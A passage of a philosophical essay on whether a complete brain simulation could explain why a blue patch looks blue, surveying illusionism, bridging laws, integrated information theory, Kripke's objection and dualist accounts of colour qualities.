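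Bayne (2026), in *What if ‘consciousness’ isn’t real?*, raises a different doubt, about whether "consciousness" is a good scientific concept. It may group things that don't belong together, or separate things that do. Bayne cites the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who argued that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the 17th century had no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness", meaning what a mental state feels like. Bayne adds that this does not settle the matter on its own, since those languages had no synonym for "quarks" either. Chalmers mentions a related 2010 study of ordinary English speakers by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, who found that people were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain. They concluded that most people have no single category covering seeing red and feeling pain. Chalmers replies that "see" often describes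 only what a system can do.

If Bayne's doubt is justified, it weakens both arguments that treat consciousness as one obvious fact and theories that call it one big illusion. But the person could drop the word "consciousness" and still say that the blue patch looks different from the green one, and ask why it looks the way it does.

### How this option could fail

Frankish's test is whether we would still insist, on reflection, that something was left over if we had a detailed and well-supported theory that explained everything people say, judge and feel inclined to believe about their own experience. But illusionists expect the illusion to persist, as visual illusions do after people learn how they work, so they predict that the patch will still strike the judge as inexplicable. The judge therefore needs signs of failure that don't depend on how obvious the quality seems.

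One result that would count against illusionism is a simulation that passed every other test of faithfulness, including making the same errors under the same interventions, but whose simulated person never found colour experience puzzling when the real person did. Researchers would first have to rule out a missing detail. If they could, something outside the simulated causes would be producing the real person's conviction, and illusionists could no longer explain it. A less serious failure would be an explanation that applied just as well to the belief about Paris, because it wouldn't explain why colour in particular seems mysterious.

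Illusionism would also fail if introspection turned out to be accurate. Suppose researchers found that the person represents the state that the patch causes only as being like the one that purple causes, unlike the one that yellow causes, easy to recognise and hard to put into words. The brain state might have all these features. The person would then be under no illusion, and that state would be a good candidate for the colour quality itself.

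## Second option: laws that link brain states to colour qualities

If the illusionists are wrong and the patch really does give the person a colour quality, we need a bridging law to get from the simulation to the look of blue. The clearest examples of bridging laws come from physics.

### How bridging laws work in physics

In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave what became the classic account of reduction. A newer theory reduces an older one, he held, if the older theory's principles follow logically from the newer theory plus some statements that connect the two vocabularies. Gases are the usual example. Take a container of volume V that holds N molecules, each of mass m, and let v² be the average of their squared speeds. A physicist who treats the molecules as tiny balls bouncing off the walls can work out the pressure P:

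PV = Nmv²/3

Temperature doesn't appear in this equation, and no further reasoning about bouncing balls would bring it in. So the physicist adds a bridging law, T = mv²/3k, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substituting it gives

PV = NkT

which is the law that people had already found by heating and squeezing gases.

For colour, the bridging law might be "whoever is in brain state B sees blue". If the simulation shows that a person is in state B, it follows from the law that the person sees blue. This is too easy as it stands, because somebody could add the law "whoever is in state B has a guardian angel" and deduce that the person has one. We need a reason to accept the first law and not the second.

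*Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (Churchland, 1985) offers an account of reduction that corrects Nagel's. Most of the older theories that scientists have reduced are false, at least in detail, so they can't follow logically from true premises. Real gases, for example, don't quite obey the gas law. Sometimes, as with gases, the error can be traced to a simplifying assumption, such as one about the molecules. But some old theories were wrong about what exists, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and no bridging law can identify caloric with anything.

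Churchland therefore proposed that scientists first deduce a close copy of the old theory from the new one, in the new theory's terms, and only then pair the copy's terms with the original's. If the copy fits well, they can say the paired properties are identical, as temperature is identical to the average energy of molecules. If it fits badly, they drop the old terms. On this account, we accept "T = mv²/3k" because it pairs two properties that behave alike in every law, and we reject the angel because it does nothing that state B could match.

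Churchland also answered the complaint that the word "blue" never appears in physics. We can deduce from the theory of molecules that water scatters certain wavelengths but not that it is "blue", just as we can deduce nothing about "temperature" until someone pairs that word with a term in the theory. Demanding more means asking physicists to predict how one culture happens to classify things. That seems right, and it answers the complaint about the word, but Levine's complaint is about the look of blue. Everything people knew about temperature has a counterpart in the molecules, whereas people dispute whether the look of blue has a counterpart in the simulation or whether only their judgements about it do.

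Churchland (2011), in *Consciousness and the introspection of 'qualitative simples'*, concedes that qualities like redness seem to have no parts and no typical causes and effects that a scientific theory could reconstruct. But he distrusts this impression because Descartes and the functionalists examined the same everyday concepts of the mind and reached opposite conclusions about its nature. He thinks a third attempt to settle the question by reflecting on those concepts shouldn't carry much weight. He allows that property dualism may turn out to be true. His argument is a good reason to be less sure that reduction is impossible, but it gives no positive reason to believe in a reduction.

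### An identity or a law of nature

We can read "whoever is in state B sees blue" as an identity or as a law of nature. If it is a law, state B and seeing blue are different things that always occur together, as a changing magnetic field always comes with an electric field.

The philosopher Herbert Feigl thought such laws would be very strange. They would connect brain events, which anyone can check, with experiences that only their owner could check. No future physics or biology would allow anyone to derive these laws from deeper ones. If the experiences had no effects of their own, they would be what Feigl called "nomological danglers" ("nomological" means "relating to laws").

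In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) agreed, and found the laws as hard to believe as the danglers. Physicists do discover new basic laws, but those relate simple things such as particles. A law connecting an experience with a particular arrangement of billions of neurons would be like nothing else in science. Smart preferred to say that the experience is the brain process, which requires no law because "you cannot correlate something with itself." A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not the burglar with himself.

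One objection is that the person can describe how the patch looks without knowing anything about neurons. Smart replied that people can talk about lightning without knowing that it is an electric discharge. When someone reports an orange after-image, he suggested, they are saying roughly that something is going on in them like what goes on when they really see an orange. The report leaves open what sort of thing this is, so it can be true of a brain process. Someone describing the blue patch would similarly be reporting something like what goes on in them when they see a clear sky. This explains how people ignorant of the brain can report on it. But it leaves open how the two occasions are alike, and a believer in qualia will answer that they are alike in how they look. Smart admitted that he was less confident of his answer to this objection than of his answer to any other he discussed.

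He also thought that no experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain events cause experiences but experiences cause nothing. He compared the dispute to one with Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that God created the earth about 6,000 years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. Gosse's theory fits all the evidence, but it requires us to accept millions of unexplained facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* likewise describes simplicity as the main support for identifying experiences with brain processes.

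The identity theory is simpler than dualism in that it requires fewer things to exist. But the identity theorist's list of which brain state is which experience is exactly as long as the dualist's list of laws, and we have to accept either list without explanation. Churchland thought that people might learn to apply neuroscientific terms directly to their own experience, as a trained musician hears particular chords where a child hears one seamless sound. With practice, someone looking at the patch might report which cone comparison had gone up and which down, and the identity might then feel natural. But someone who believed that the experience merely accompanied the brain state could learn to make the same reports, so the training wouldn't show which view was right.

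### What vision scientists already assume

Researchers who study colour routinely use bridging laws, usually without deciding between these readings. The German psychologist Georg Elias Müller wrote some down in *Zur Psychophysik der Gesichtsempfindungen*, a study of visual sensation that began to appear in 1896. According to the encyclopedia entry *Müller, Georg Elias*, he proposed five "psychophysical axioms" relating brain events to perception. One holds that sensations are equal, similar or different to the extent that the brain processes behind them are. Another holds that the brain process behind a sensation can vary in as many ways as the sensation can. People can tell colours apart by hue, lightness and saturation, so by this axiom the brain process behind colour must be able to vary in three ways.

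In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley proposed a more cautious "linking hypothesis", that if two stimuli cause the sense organs to send indistinguishable signals to the brain, the sensations must be indistinguishable too. In *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) give the example that two lights must look the same if they have the same effect on all three types of cone. The hypothesis doesn't work in reverse, because damage to the cortex can make someone see lights as the same colour even though the lights affect the cones differently.

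Morgan and colleagues express the underlying idea mathematically by treating sensations as a function of brain states. A function can give the same output for several inputs, but never two outputs for one input, so two different experiences require two different brain states. Researchers can therefore infer differences between brain states from what people can tell apart. Brindley called observations of this sort Class A. As a rough test, an observation is Class A if an experimenter could train a pigeon to make it. Brindley put observations of how things look, such as how many pure hues there are, in Class B, and Morgan and colleagues say that these have no clear linking hypothesis. The British physicist W. S. Stiles made only Class A observations and would decline to say how many pure hues there were.

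In 1984 the vision scientist Davida Teller sorted the assumptions of this kind in her colleagues' work into five families. The colour examples here mostly use findings from earlier sections.

| Family | What it assumes | A colour example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The same brain state brings the same experience | Two lights with the same effect on the cones look alike |
| Similarity | Similar brain states bring similar experiences | Blue and purple are neighbours on the V4 ring and look alike |
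| Mutual exclusivity | States that can't occur together bring experiences that can't | A cell can't fire above and below its resting rate at once, and nobody sees a reddish green |
| Simplicity | A specially simple state brings a specially simple experience | A hue looks pure when one of the two cone comparisons is zero |
| Analogy | Activity that resembles an aspect of experience produces it | Cells respond most to the lights that people rate as bluest, so they produce the look of blue |

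The assumptions differ in strength. The simplicity example is false, since most of the pure hues lie well away from the axes of the graph of cone comparisons. Analogy is the riskiest, because a cell's response can resemble people's ratings without contributing to them. The identity family is close to certain for anyone who thinks experience depends on the brain, but it implies only that some function takes brain states to experiences, without specifying which one.

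### Two laws for one patch

The example patch has a neural hue angle of about 124 degrees, calculated from the two cone comparisons. For simplicity, we assume that this angle is the whole of the brain state behind the hue. We can describe the hue a person experiences by using the experience of a judge with normal vision as a scale. "Hue 124" means the way things look to the judge when the judge's own neural angle is 124, and so on round the circle. We can now compare two possible laws about the person.

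- The direct law: the hue experienced is the angle.
- The mirror law: the hue experienced is 180 degrees minus the angle.

Under the direct law, the patch looks the same to the person as to the judge. Under the mirror law, it has a hue of 180 − 124 = 56, which the judge would call a reddish purple. Here are three lights under both laws, using the average settings for pure yellow and purple that Manalansan and colleagues measured.

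| Light | Neural angle | Hue under the direct law | Hue under the mirror law | What the person says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch | 124 | 124 | 56 | "Blue" |
| A purple | 96 | 96 | 84 | "Purple" |
| A pure yellow | 293 | 293 | 247 | "Yellow" |

The last column is the same under both laws because the neural angle causes the words, and both laws start from the same angle. The person learned "blue" as the name of whatever look goes with 124. Similarity judgements don't distinguish the laws either, because under both the patch is 28 degrees from the purple and 169 degrees from the yellow. The complete simulation predicts all of these reports, and attaching the mirror law to it would make its predictions no better or worse.

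The direct law looks simpler only because we chose to plot L − M from left to right. If we had plotted M − L instead, the patch's angle would have been 56, and the law that gives it a hue of 124 would have been the one with "180 degrees minus" in it.

The judge's own case is more useful. The direct law is true of the judge because of how we set up the scale. If the person's brain is like the judge's, the mirror law could be true of the person only if similar brains had very different experiences, and something other than the brain would have to explain the difference. Most people will reasonably reject that. But this argument relies on one example and assumes what a sceptic about other people's colours wants to question. It also requires a judge who has seen colours, so it would not help Horst's Martian.

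The uneven spacing of the hues also counts against the mirror law. The person says that yellow-green (272) and orange (316) look very different, with pure yellow between them. Under the mirror law, those lights have hues of 268 and 224, which the judge would call a yellowish green and a nearly pure green. The person would then be reporting a pure yellow between two greens. So the mirror law fits every report only if the person is badly wrong about their own colours. We can rule it out if we assume that people are mostly right about which of their experiences are alike. This assumption applies Müller's axiom of similarity to judgements.

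An opponent could then drop the mirror law and propose that the person has a set of alien hues with the right spacing. No report counts against this proposal. To answer it, a theory would have to show why a neural angle of 124 has the particular look it does, and a list pairing neural angles with hues would not explain that.

### An experience as a structure of causes and effects

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, is the most detailed attempt to supply this. Tononi's group starts from experience. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026), a chapter that Tononi co-wrote, argues that the identity theorists of the 1950s and 60s were left with "brute" identities because they started from the physics of the brain and hoped to arrive at experience.

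The group starts by introspecting to find properties that every experience must have, such as being unified and having parts that are related to one another. They then translate each property into a requirement on the physical system. For example, the system must affect itself as a whole in a way that its separate parts do not.

To find the structure of a particular experience, a researcher takes the system in its present state and considers every group of its units, from single units up to the whole system. For each group, the researcher asks what its state implies about the system's previous and next states, and whether the group's parts, taken separately, would imply just as much. If they would not, the group is a "distinction". Overlaps between the causes and effects of different distinctions are "relations". Distinctions and relations together form a cause–effect structure. The theory's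 central claim is that the quality of the experience is identical with the form of this structure. The amount of experience is a number called Φ (phi), the sum of the contributions of each distinction and relation.

The best worked-out case is the feel of space. In 2019 Andrew Haun and Tononi argued that visual space feels spread out because it consists of countless overlapping spots, large and small. Some include others, some touch, and neighbouring spots join to make larger ones. They then simulated a few units connected in a grid, worked out the cause–effect structure, and found that its distinctions were related in the same ways as the spots. Roughly, in a row of three units, the left pair and the right pair overlap at the middle unit, as two stretches of a line can overlap. They predicted that changing the connections in the relevant part of the brain should warp experienced space even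 if the cells' activity stayed the same. The group has since given similar accounts of the flow of time and of seeing objects.

This goes beyond a list of pairs, because Haun and Tononi described the experience first, and the structure they calculated could have failed to match the description. But they chose which features of space to look for, and the match covers only part of how space looks. A stretch of skin also has spots that include, touch and join one another, yet an itch on the arm doesn't feel like a patch of the visual field.

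Colour is much harder, because we find no parts in the look of blue when we introspect. The group hypothesises that small, densely connected sets of colour-selective cells, which they call cliques, have a type of cause–effect structure called a kernel, with one kernel for each colour. Hendren and colleagues acknowledge that the colour kernel is "just a placeholder for now", and nobody has worked one out.

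Their proposal, from August 2026, goes in the opposite direction. Researchers would start with similarity judgements such as those Kawakita and colleagues collected, and work out the cause–effect structures of the cliques, or of simplified models of them. They would then look for a pattern shared by those structures under which the kernels for two colours are as similar as the colours are. That pattern would be a candidate for what makes a kernel a colour kernel, and researchers could use it to infer the inner structure of blue that people can't find by introspection. The matching program that Kawakita and colleagues used on maps of colours might help compare the kernels.

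The practical difficulties are large. The number of groups to consider doubles with each extra unit, so a clique of 30 units has more than a billion. Nobody knows where the cliques are, either. Hendren and colleagues suggest cells in early visual cortex, but Brouwer and Heeger found that activity patterns follow the way colours look in V4 and not in V1. The theory is about causal structure, not activity patterns, so this finding doesn't rule out early visual cortex, but it is a reason to look further along the visual pathway.

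A larger problem is that even a successful match would be hard to interpret. For space, the theory's supporters could compare the calculated structure with a description of the experience itself, but for colour they would have only the similarities, the same limitation that allowed for the alien hues. They could also search a complicated enough structure until some pattern in it fitted the data by luck. A fairer test would choose the pattern using half of the colours and check whether it predicted the similarities among the rest. If it did, we would have strong evidence that colour similarity comes from the cliques. Someone who already accepted the identity could then say what the look of blue consists of. Hendren and colleagues think the theory also answers Newman's objection, because each quality has its own inner structure that grounds its relations to the others. That would be an advantage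 over the proposal that a colour is just its place on a map, but nobody has yet worked out the inner structure of blue.

A complete simulation would contain the facts needed to calculate these structures, but on this theory an ordinary computer running it would not have the person's experience.

### Testing the laws

In 2021 Kleiner and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel published a general argument about how to test a theory of this kind. The tester uses the theory and data about a person's brain to predict what that person experiences, and compares this with an independent inference about the experience, usually based on what the person says. If the two don't match, that counts against the theory.

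The theory seems to be either already refuted or untestable, because a different system could give exactly the same reports while working differently inside. If the theory makes a different prediction for that system, then in at least one of the two systems its prediction disagrees with the experience we infer from the reports, and the theory is false. If the theory always makes the same prediction for systems that give the same reports, prediction and inference can never disagree, and nobody can test it.

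A person born with the L − M signal reversed, like Nida-Rümelin's pseudonormal people, would test the direct law. The patch would give this person a neural angle of 56, and they would call it "blue" like everyone else. The direct law predicts that they see reddish purple, but their words suggest blue. Under a functionalist law, seeing blue is whatever leads people to call things "blue", match them with the sky and so on. Such a law would never be wrong, so no case would test it.

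Kleiner and Hoel looked for a way between these extremes, in which a system's reports depend partly, but not completely, on the facts that the theory uses. A defender of the direct law can also deny that the reversed person's words are good evidence, since scientists often trust an instrument only if it was built in the usual way. This reply seems reasonable, but researchers would then be testing the law only on ordinary brains and assuming that it held for unusual ones.

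Most experiments don't get as far as this difficulty. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. They also cite a survey of the experiments that bear on the theories. Researchers had designed 35% of these experiments in advance to test a theory's predictions, 7% tested more than one theory at once, and only 15% challenged a theory. They recommend adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on what each theory predicts.

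The largest so far appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both theories, compared integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory. Workspace theory holds that people are conscious of information that the brain broadcasts widely, with frontal areas playing a large part. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording brain activity in three ways. Integrated information theorists had predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the image did, which it did in some areas. They had also predicted lasting synchrony among areas there, which the researchers did not find. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of frontal activity when the image disappeared. This burst was mostly absent, and frontal areas carried only some of the information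 about what people saw.

These were fair tests of where and when the two theories' supporters expect the activity behind an experience to occur, but they did not test which quality goes with which activity. The supporters of integrated information theory would have made the same predictions if they had believed that blue things looked reddish purple to everyone but themselves.

### Kripke's objection to the identity

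Smart thought that the identity of an experience with a brain process was contingent, meaning that it could have been false. He said much the same about lightning, which is an electric discharge, though we can imagine that it isn't. But Kripke's point about water and H₂O, from the 1970 lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, applies to all identities of this kind. If they are true, they could not have been false. This is a problem for the claim that state B is identical to the look of blue.

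1. "The look of blue" and "state B" each pick out the same thing in every possible situation we use them to describe.
2. So if the look of blue is state B, there is no possible situation in which one occurs without the other.
3. It seems possible for one to occur without the other.
4. In other cases, such as heat and the motion of molecules, we can explain why separation seems possible although it isn't. We can't explain it in the same way here.
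5. So the look of blue is probably not state B.

Step 4 matters most. Kripke said that when we think we are imagining heat without moving molecules, we are really imagining something else that *feels* like heat to people, which is possible. We can't make the same mistake about the look of blue, because anything that seems exactly like the look of blue is the look of blue. So Smart can't treat the patch as he treated lightning. Chalmers also relies on Kripke's point in the zombie argument.

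The same objection doesn't apply to a law of nature, because laws of nature could presumably have been different. Someone who accepts Kripke's argument can keep the direct law and give up the claim that it is an identity, but must then accept Feigl's danglers.

The identity theorist can still look for another explanation of why separation seems possible. The best-known one is based on how people think about their own experience.

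### Concepts that would hide an identity

Philosophers have called this reply the phenomenal concept strategy since Daniel Stoljar named it in 2005. Its supporters accept that nobody could work out how blue looks from the simulation. They attribute this to the concepts involved, and claim that nobody could work it out even if the identity were true.

Brian Loar compared our concepts of our experiences with the way we might think about an unfamiliar plant. Someone who sees a strange succulent in the California desert soon learns to recognise others of that kind, and can think "one of those" without having a name or a botanical description for it. A botanist might describe the same kind by its genes, and nobody could tell just by comparing the two ideas that they were about the same kind of plant. In the same way, the person looking at the patch can think "that look" by recognising a state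 of their own brain, while a neuroscientist thinks of the same state as a hue angle of 124.

Papineau adds that when we think about a colour's look, we usually have the experience or imagine it, so the thought contains an example of the look, much as a quotation contains the word it refers to. When we think "neurons with an angle of 124", we neither see nor imagine blue. We conclude that the neurons leave out the look of blue, though only our thought about them lacks it. Papineau calls this mistake the antipathetic fallacy because it is the reverse of attributing feelings to things that have none.

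If this is right, Kripke's step 4 fails. State B seems possible without the look because we can use either concept without the other, whether or not the concepts refer to two different things. Similarly, Mary is surprised when she leaves her room because she gains a new way of thinking about a brain state she already knew under another description.

Researchers could also check one of the strategy's claims in the simulation. They could find out whether the person reuses the brain states involved in seeing blue when thinking about how blue looks, and whether these thoughts lack links to the person's knowledge of neuroscience, as expected. But the strategy doesn't help us choose among the candidate identities, because either the direct law or a law with alien hues would seem arbitrary to us if it were true.

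Chalmers has argued that the strategy can't succeed, whatever the special feature of our concepts turns out to be. He asks whether we can conceive of a creature that is physically just like us but lacks that feature.

If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of us without C, then the physical facts don't explain C any better than they explain the look of blue, and the explanatory gap remains. If we can't, then a zombie would have C as well. But Chalmers says a zombie is not in our position, because we are right when we say we have experiences and the zombie is wrong when it says the same. So C can't explain our position.

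Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet reply by rejecting the claim about the zombie. They suggest that its word "experience" would refer to whatever states it recognises using its own concepts, which they call "schmenomenal" states. The zombie has those states, so what it says is true, and it has reasons as good as ours for saying it. Its situation would then be like ours in every way that C has to explain.

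This reply is fair, because Chalmers can't assume that the zombie is worse off than we are when he is arguing with people who deny that there could be a zombie. But if the zombie's talk of schmenomenal states is as well founded as our talk of experience, then C explains why creatures like us would find the look of blue puzzling whether or not anything looked blue to them. An illusionist could accept that. Those who hold the identity reading think the look is real, so they need a reason to believe this that the zombie doesn't share, and the zombie would also give the natural reason, which is that it can see the patch.

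## Third option: colour qualities as properties beyond the physical

Property dualists accept Kripke's objection and treat the bridging law as a law of nature that connects two different properties of one person. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, counts dualism among the theories that a significant minority of philosophers hold.

A physicist who works out a gas's temperature from its molecules also relies on a bridging law. That law adds nothing to the gas, because two gases with the same molecules moving in the same ways can't differ in temperature. The dualist's law does add something, because if it changed while every particle in the person's brain stayed the same, the patch might look green, or might not look any way at all. Chalmers illustrates this with an image from Kripke, in which God would still have had work to do after creating all the physical facts.

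Chalmers calls his version naturalistic dualism. It involves no soul and no exceptions to physics. He compares experience with electromagnetism, which nineteenth-century physicists failed to explain mechanically. James Clerk Maxwell explained it by treating charge and electromagnetic forces as basic, with basic laws of their own. Chalmers wants to treat experience the same way, and he expects its laws to be simple. A complete simulation plus those laws would explain why the patch looks blue, roughly as Maxwell's laws explain why a compass needle turns near a live wire.

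One possible objection is that such a law doesn't show *how* a brain state produces a look. Chalmers replies that Newton's opponents asked how one body could pull on another across empty space, and that people learned to live without an answer. But Einstein later explained gravity as a curvature of space and time, so the example also supports the objection.

Searle thinks that brains cause experience and that this isn't dualism, since H₂O molecules cause liquidity and nobody considers that dualism. Chalmers replies that liquidity follows from the facts about the molecules, whereas Searle himself allows that a zombie is possible. Chalmers seems right about this.

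### The steam whistle

If the look of blue is an extra property, we need to know what it does. Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, answered that experiences do nothing. He had repeated experiments in which frogs with parts of their brains removed still hopped and swam, though he took them to be unconscious. He concluded that an animal's consciousness is a by-product of how its body works and has no more influence on the body than a steam whistle has on a locomotive's machinery. He extended this to people, holding that the feeling of deciding to do something is a sign of the brain state that causes the action.

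This is epiphenomenalism, and the frogs are weak evidence for it. They may show that hopping doesn't require consciousness, but describing a colour might.

Jackson (1982) defended the narrower claim in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* that *qualia* make no difference to the physical world. He left open whether they affect other mental states, and he answered three objections.

The first is that pain obviously makes people pull away. Jackson pointed to a Western in which Lee Marvin's fist crosses the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back. The projector and the film cause both images, although the first seems to cause the second. In the same way, a brain process might cause both the look of blue and the word "blue".

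Another objection is that evolution favours useful traits, so useless qualia should not have evolved. Jackson replied that useless traits can come along with useful ones. A polar bear's heavy coat slows the bear down, but a warm coat had to be heavy.

Jackson thought behaviour could be evidence of other people's qualia even if qualia don't affect behaviour. Someone who reads in *The Times* that Spurs won has good evidence that *The Telegraph* reports it too, although neither paper copies the other. The reader infers the result of the match from one report, and the other report from the result. He thought we could likewise reason from a person's words back to their brain, and from their brain to their qualia.

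Jackson granted that such qualia explain nothing and that nobody can see how they fit into science. He thought we should expect this ignorance, because natural selection never favoured creatures who understood qualia. He imagined clever sea slugs on the ocean floor whose sciences work well there but leave out most of the universe. The analogy makes our ignorance about qualia unsurprising, but the same reasoning would apply to anything that is useless to understand, including things that don't exist.

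### The exclusion argument

Epiphenomenalists don't usually start out wanting qualia to be idle. An argument pushes them there.

1. When the person says "I see blue", their throat and mouth move, and these movements are physical events.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This is causal closure.
3. An event with one sufficient cause doesn't have a separate second one, except in coincidences such as two bullets hitting a victim at the same instant.
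4. The look of blue is not physical, and it is separate from the physical causes.
5. So the look of blue doesn't cause the person to say "I see blue".

The complete simulation makes the argument vivid because it produces the words even though the program has no variable for how blue looks.

| Response | What it does with the argument | What its supporters have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | Accepts the conclusion | That people know about qualia which never affect what they say |
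| Interactionism | Rejects step 2 | That physics leaves gaps in the brain |
| Overdetermination | Rejects step 3 | That every remark about colour has two full causes |
| Russellian monism | Rejects the second half of step 4 | That the physical causes have an inner nature related to experience |

Overdetermination is more plausible than it sounds. If a law ties the look of blue to the brain state, it is no coincidence that the two causes always occur together. Chalmers thinks the idea deserves to be taken seriously, though he doesn't pursue it. But the look would still cause nothing that the brain state wouldn't have caused alone.

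A dualist could also say that one thing causes another whenever the second regularly follows the first. On this view, the look of blue does cause the words. Chalmers rejects this because some regularities clearly aren't causal, such as the match between identical twins' hair colours.

One might object that the argument would also show that memory does nothing, since neurons alone can explain why someone remembers a phone number. Chalmers answers that memory follows from facts about the neurons, so an explanation in terms of neurons is already an explanation in terms of memory. Similarly, if a man wants a girlfriend because he is male and unmarried, his being a bachelor is still relevant. Dualists can't say the same about the look of blue, because on their view it doesn't follow from anything physical.

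If the look of blue *is* the brain state, as identity theorists hold, it causes whatever the brain state causes. Causal closure is probably the best reason for preferring an identity to a law linking the two, although Chalmers thinks the gain is small. He argues that anyone who admits that zombies are conceivable must also admit that we can explain a person's words completely without implying that anything looks blue.

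### Knowing about blue without its help

Chalmers applies the difficulty to himself. His zombie twin also writes a long book on consciousness and claims to love deep greens and purples. Everything the twin writes has a physical explanation that applies equally to Chalmers, so his experience is irrelevant to explaining why he says he has it. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement.

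If colour qualities have no effect on our judgements, a person looking at a patch would have judged "this looks blue to me" even if nothing had looked blue. I don't know that John is in the pool if neither John nor the pool helped cause my belief that he is. A critic will say that the judgement about blue is not knowledge either, and that dualists have therefore undermined the evidence they started from.

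Chalmers replies that we don't know about our experiences through causes. Any causal link might fail, so knowledge based on one would always leave room for doubt. A brain in a vat could have the same experience of a table with no table there. But things couldn't seem the same to someone who had no experience, because the experience is part of how things seem. Having an experience justifies the belief that one has it, though a person can still be wrong about its details, for instance when distracted.

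Chalmers also replies that the zombie doesn't have the same belief. If Papineau is right that a thought about a colour's look contains an example of that look, the zombie can't have the thought, because it has no such example. Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, compares this way of thinking about a look to thinking about a tune by humming it when you have forgotten its name.

Robert Kirk objected that the person must first have access to how the colour looks. Suppose the brain processes behind our experiences also produce tiny electric currents that match them in every detail and affect nothing. Nobody would be aware of these currents. Epiphenomenal qualia are also by-products that match brain processes and affect nothing, so why would we be aware of them?

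Yetter-Chappell answers that Kirk still pictures the person as a physical thing with qualia attached. A dualist should hold that qualia, unlike the currents, are part of the person and of their beliefs. The person then needs no causal link to their qualia to be aware of them. This makes the position consistent, and I think it is the natural reply for a dualist. But it builds the awareness into the definition of a person, which critics will find too easy.

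Jackson came to think that no such reply works. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he proposes a rough rule that our opinions shouldn't go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. We know what red is like even when we aren't seeing it, because seeing it left a trace in memory. That trace has purely physical causes, so by this rule what we know about red can't go beyond the physical facts. He also partly withdrew the newspaper analogy. We know that papers report the same matches only because newspapers have affected us over the years, whereas epiphenomenal qualia have never affected anyone's brain.

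The point about memory is the hardest for Chalmers to answer. Being acquainted with the look of blue may justify what a person believes while looking at the patch. By the evening they have only a memory trace, and the look of blue did not help cause it. Yetter-Chappell recognises the problem and offers epiphenomenalists a separate account of memory. Even if that account succeeds, the person's words would be the same whether or not anything looked blue to them, so published arguments for dualism are a strange kind of evidence for their readers.

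### If blueness moved neurons

Interactionists avoid all this by rejecting causal closure. They hold that the look of blue helps cause the person to say "blue". David Lewis, quoted in Koksvik's *In Defence of Interactionism* (2006), called this everyday dualism a worthy opponent, "daring to face empirical refutation", but expected that physical explanation would eventually make it not credible. The physicist Avshalom Elitzur argued for interactionism on the grounds that people talk about consciousness, and suggested that the second law of thermodynamics might be false.

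If interactionists are right, a simulation that contains only known physics will come to behave differently from the real brain. Interactionists most often look for the difference in quantum events, whose outcomes physicists can predict only as probabilities. The neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that units of mind he called psychons influence these outcomes. Chalmers points out that this influence should leave a detectable pattern in events that are random according to standard quantum mechanics.

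Suppose, with invented figures, that physics gives a synapse in the person's visual cortex a 50% chance of releasing its transmitter whenever a spike arrives, and that the look of blue raises the chance to 51%. Over 62,500 spikes, physics predicts 31,250 releases, with a standard deviation of 125. The look of blue would raise the expected number to 31,875, which is five standard deviations higher. An excess that large would almost never occur by chance.

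An excess alone wouldn't show that a colour quality was responsible, since the simulation might have left out some ordinary chemical. Researchers would want the excess to remain as they added physical detail to the simulation. They would also want it to depend on the experience rather than the light, appearing when the person noticed the patch and disappearing when they didn't notice the same patch. Even then, a physicalist could look for an unknown physical force to explain it.

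Chalmers suggests a cruder test, which is to simulate the brain with random numbers in place of the quantum events. If the mind normally steers those events, the simulated person should behave less sensibly than the real one, and perhaps stop making remarks like "I am seeing red now". He thinks this result is very unlikely.

Nobody can run either test yet. The simulated fly's failure to stand up doesn't support interactionism, because its makers had only guessed at the strengths of its synapses. The evidence for closure is indirect. Physiologists explain a neuron's spikes by the flow of ions across its membrane, and there is no accepted case of a cell firing in a way that known physics excludes. This is a good reason to expect the simulation to match, but not proof, because a bias of one percentage point would be hard to detect amid the ordinary noise of a living synapse.

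Some physicists have interpreted quantum mechanics to mean that a system with several possible states settles into one only when a conscious observer measures it. This also denies that the physical world is causally closed, but determining the state of an instrument is very different from helping to cause someone to say "blue".

Interactionism would also explain less than it appears to. If researchers found the divergence and added psychons and their effects to the program until it matched the brain again, the new simulation would be complete. It would describe how psychons affect neurons and one another, but someone could understand all of this without learning that psychons had anything to do with how blue looks. Porter's question would therefore arise again about psychons.

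### Why the laws fit so well

If a law can pair any brain state with any quality, the actual pairings look suspiciously well suited to our behaviour. The 2026 Scientific American opinion article *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* introduces the problem with pain–pleasure inverts, creatures physically just like us that feel pleasure when stabbed and agony when they eat. The pleasure makes them scream and run away, and the agony keeps them eating. Anyone who thinks zombies are conceivable should find these creatures conceivable too, which raises the question of why we aren't like them.

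Evolution doesn't explain why injury is paired with pain rather than pleasure. Natural selection explains why injury causes a state that makes animals flee, but inverts, which feel pleasure when injured, would flee just as well and leave just as many descendants. The comparison with the polar bear's coat doesn't help either, because a warm coat had to be heavy, given the materials available, whereas on the dualist's view the law could have paired injury with pleasure.

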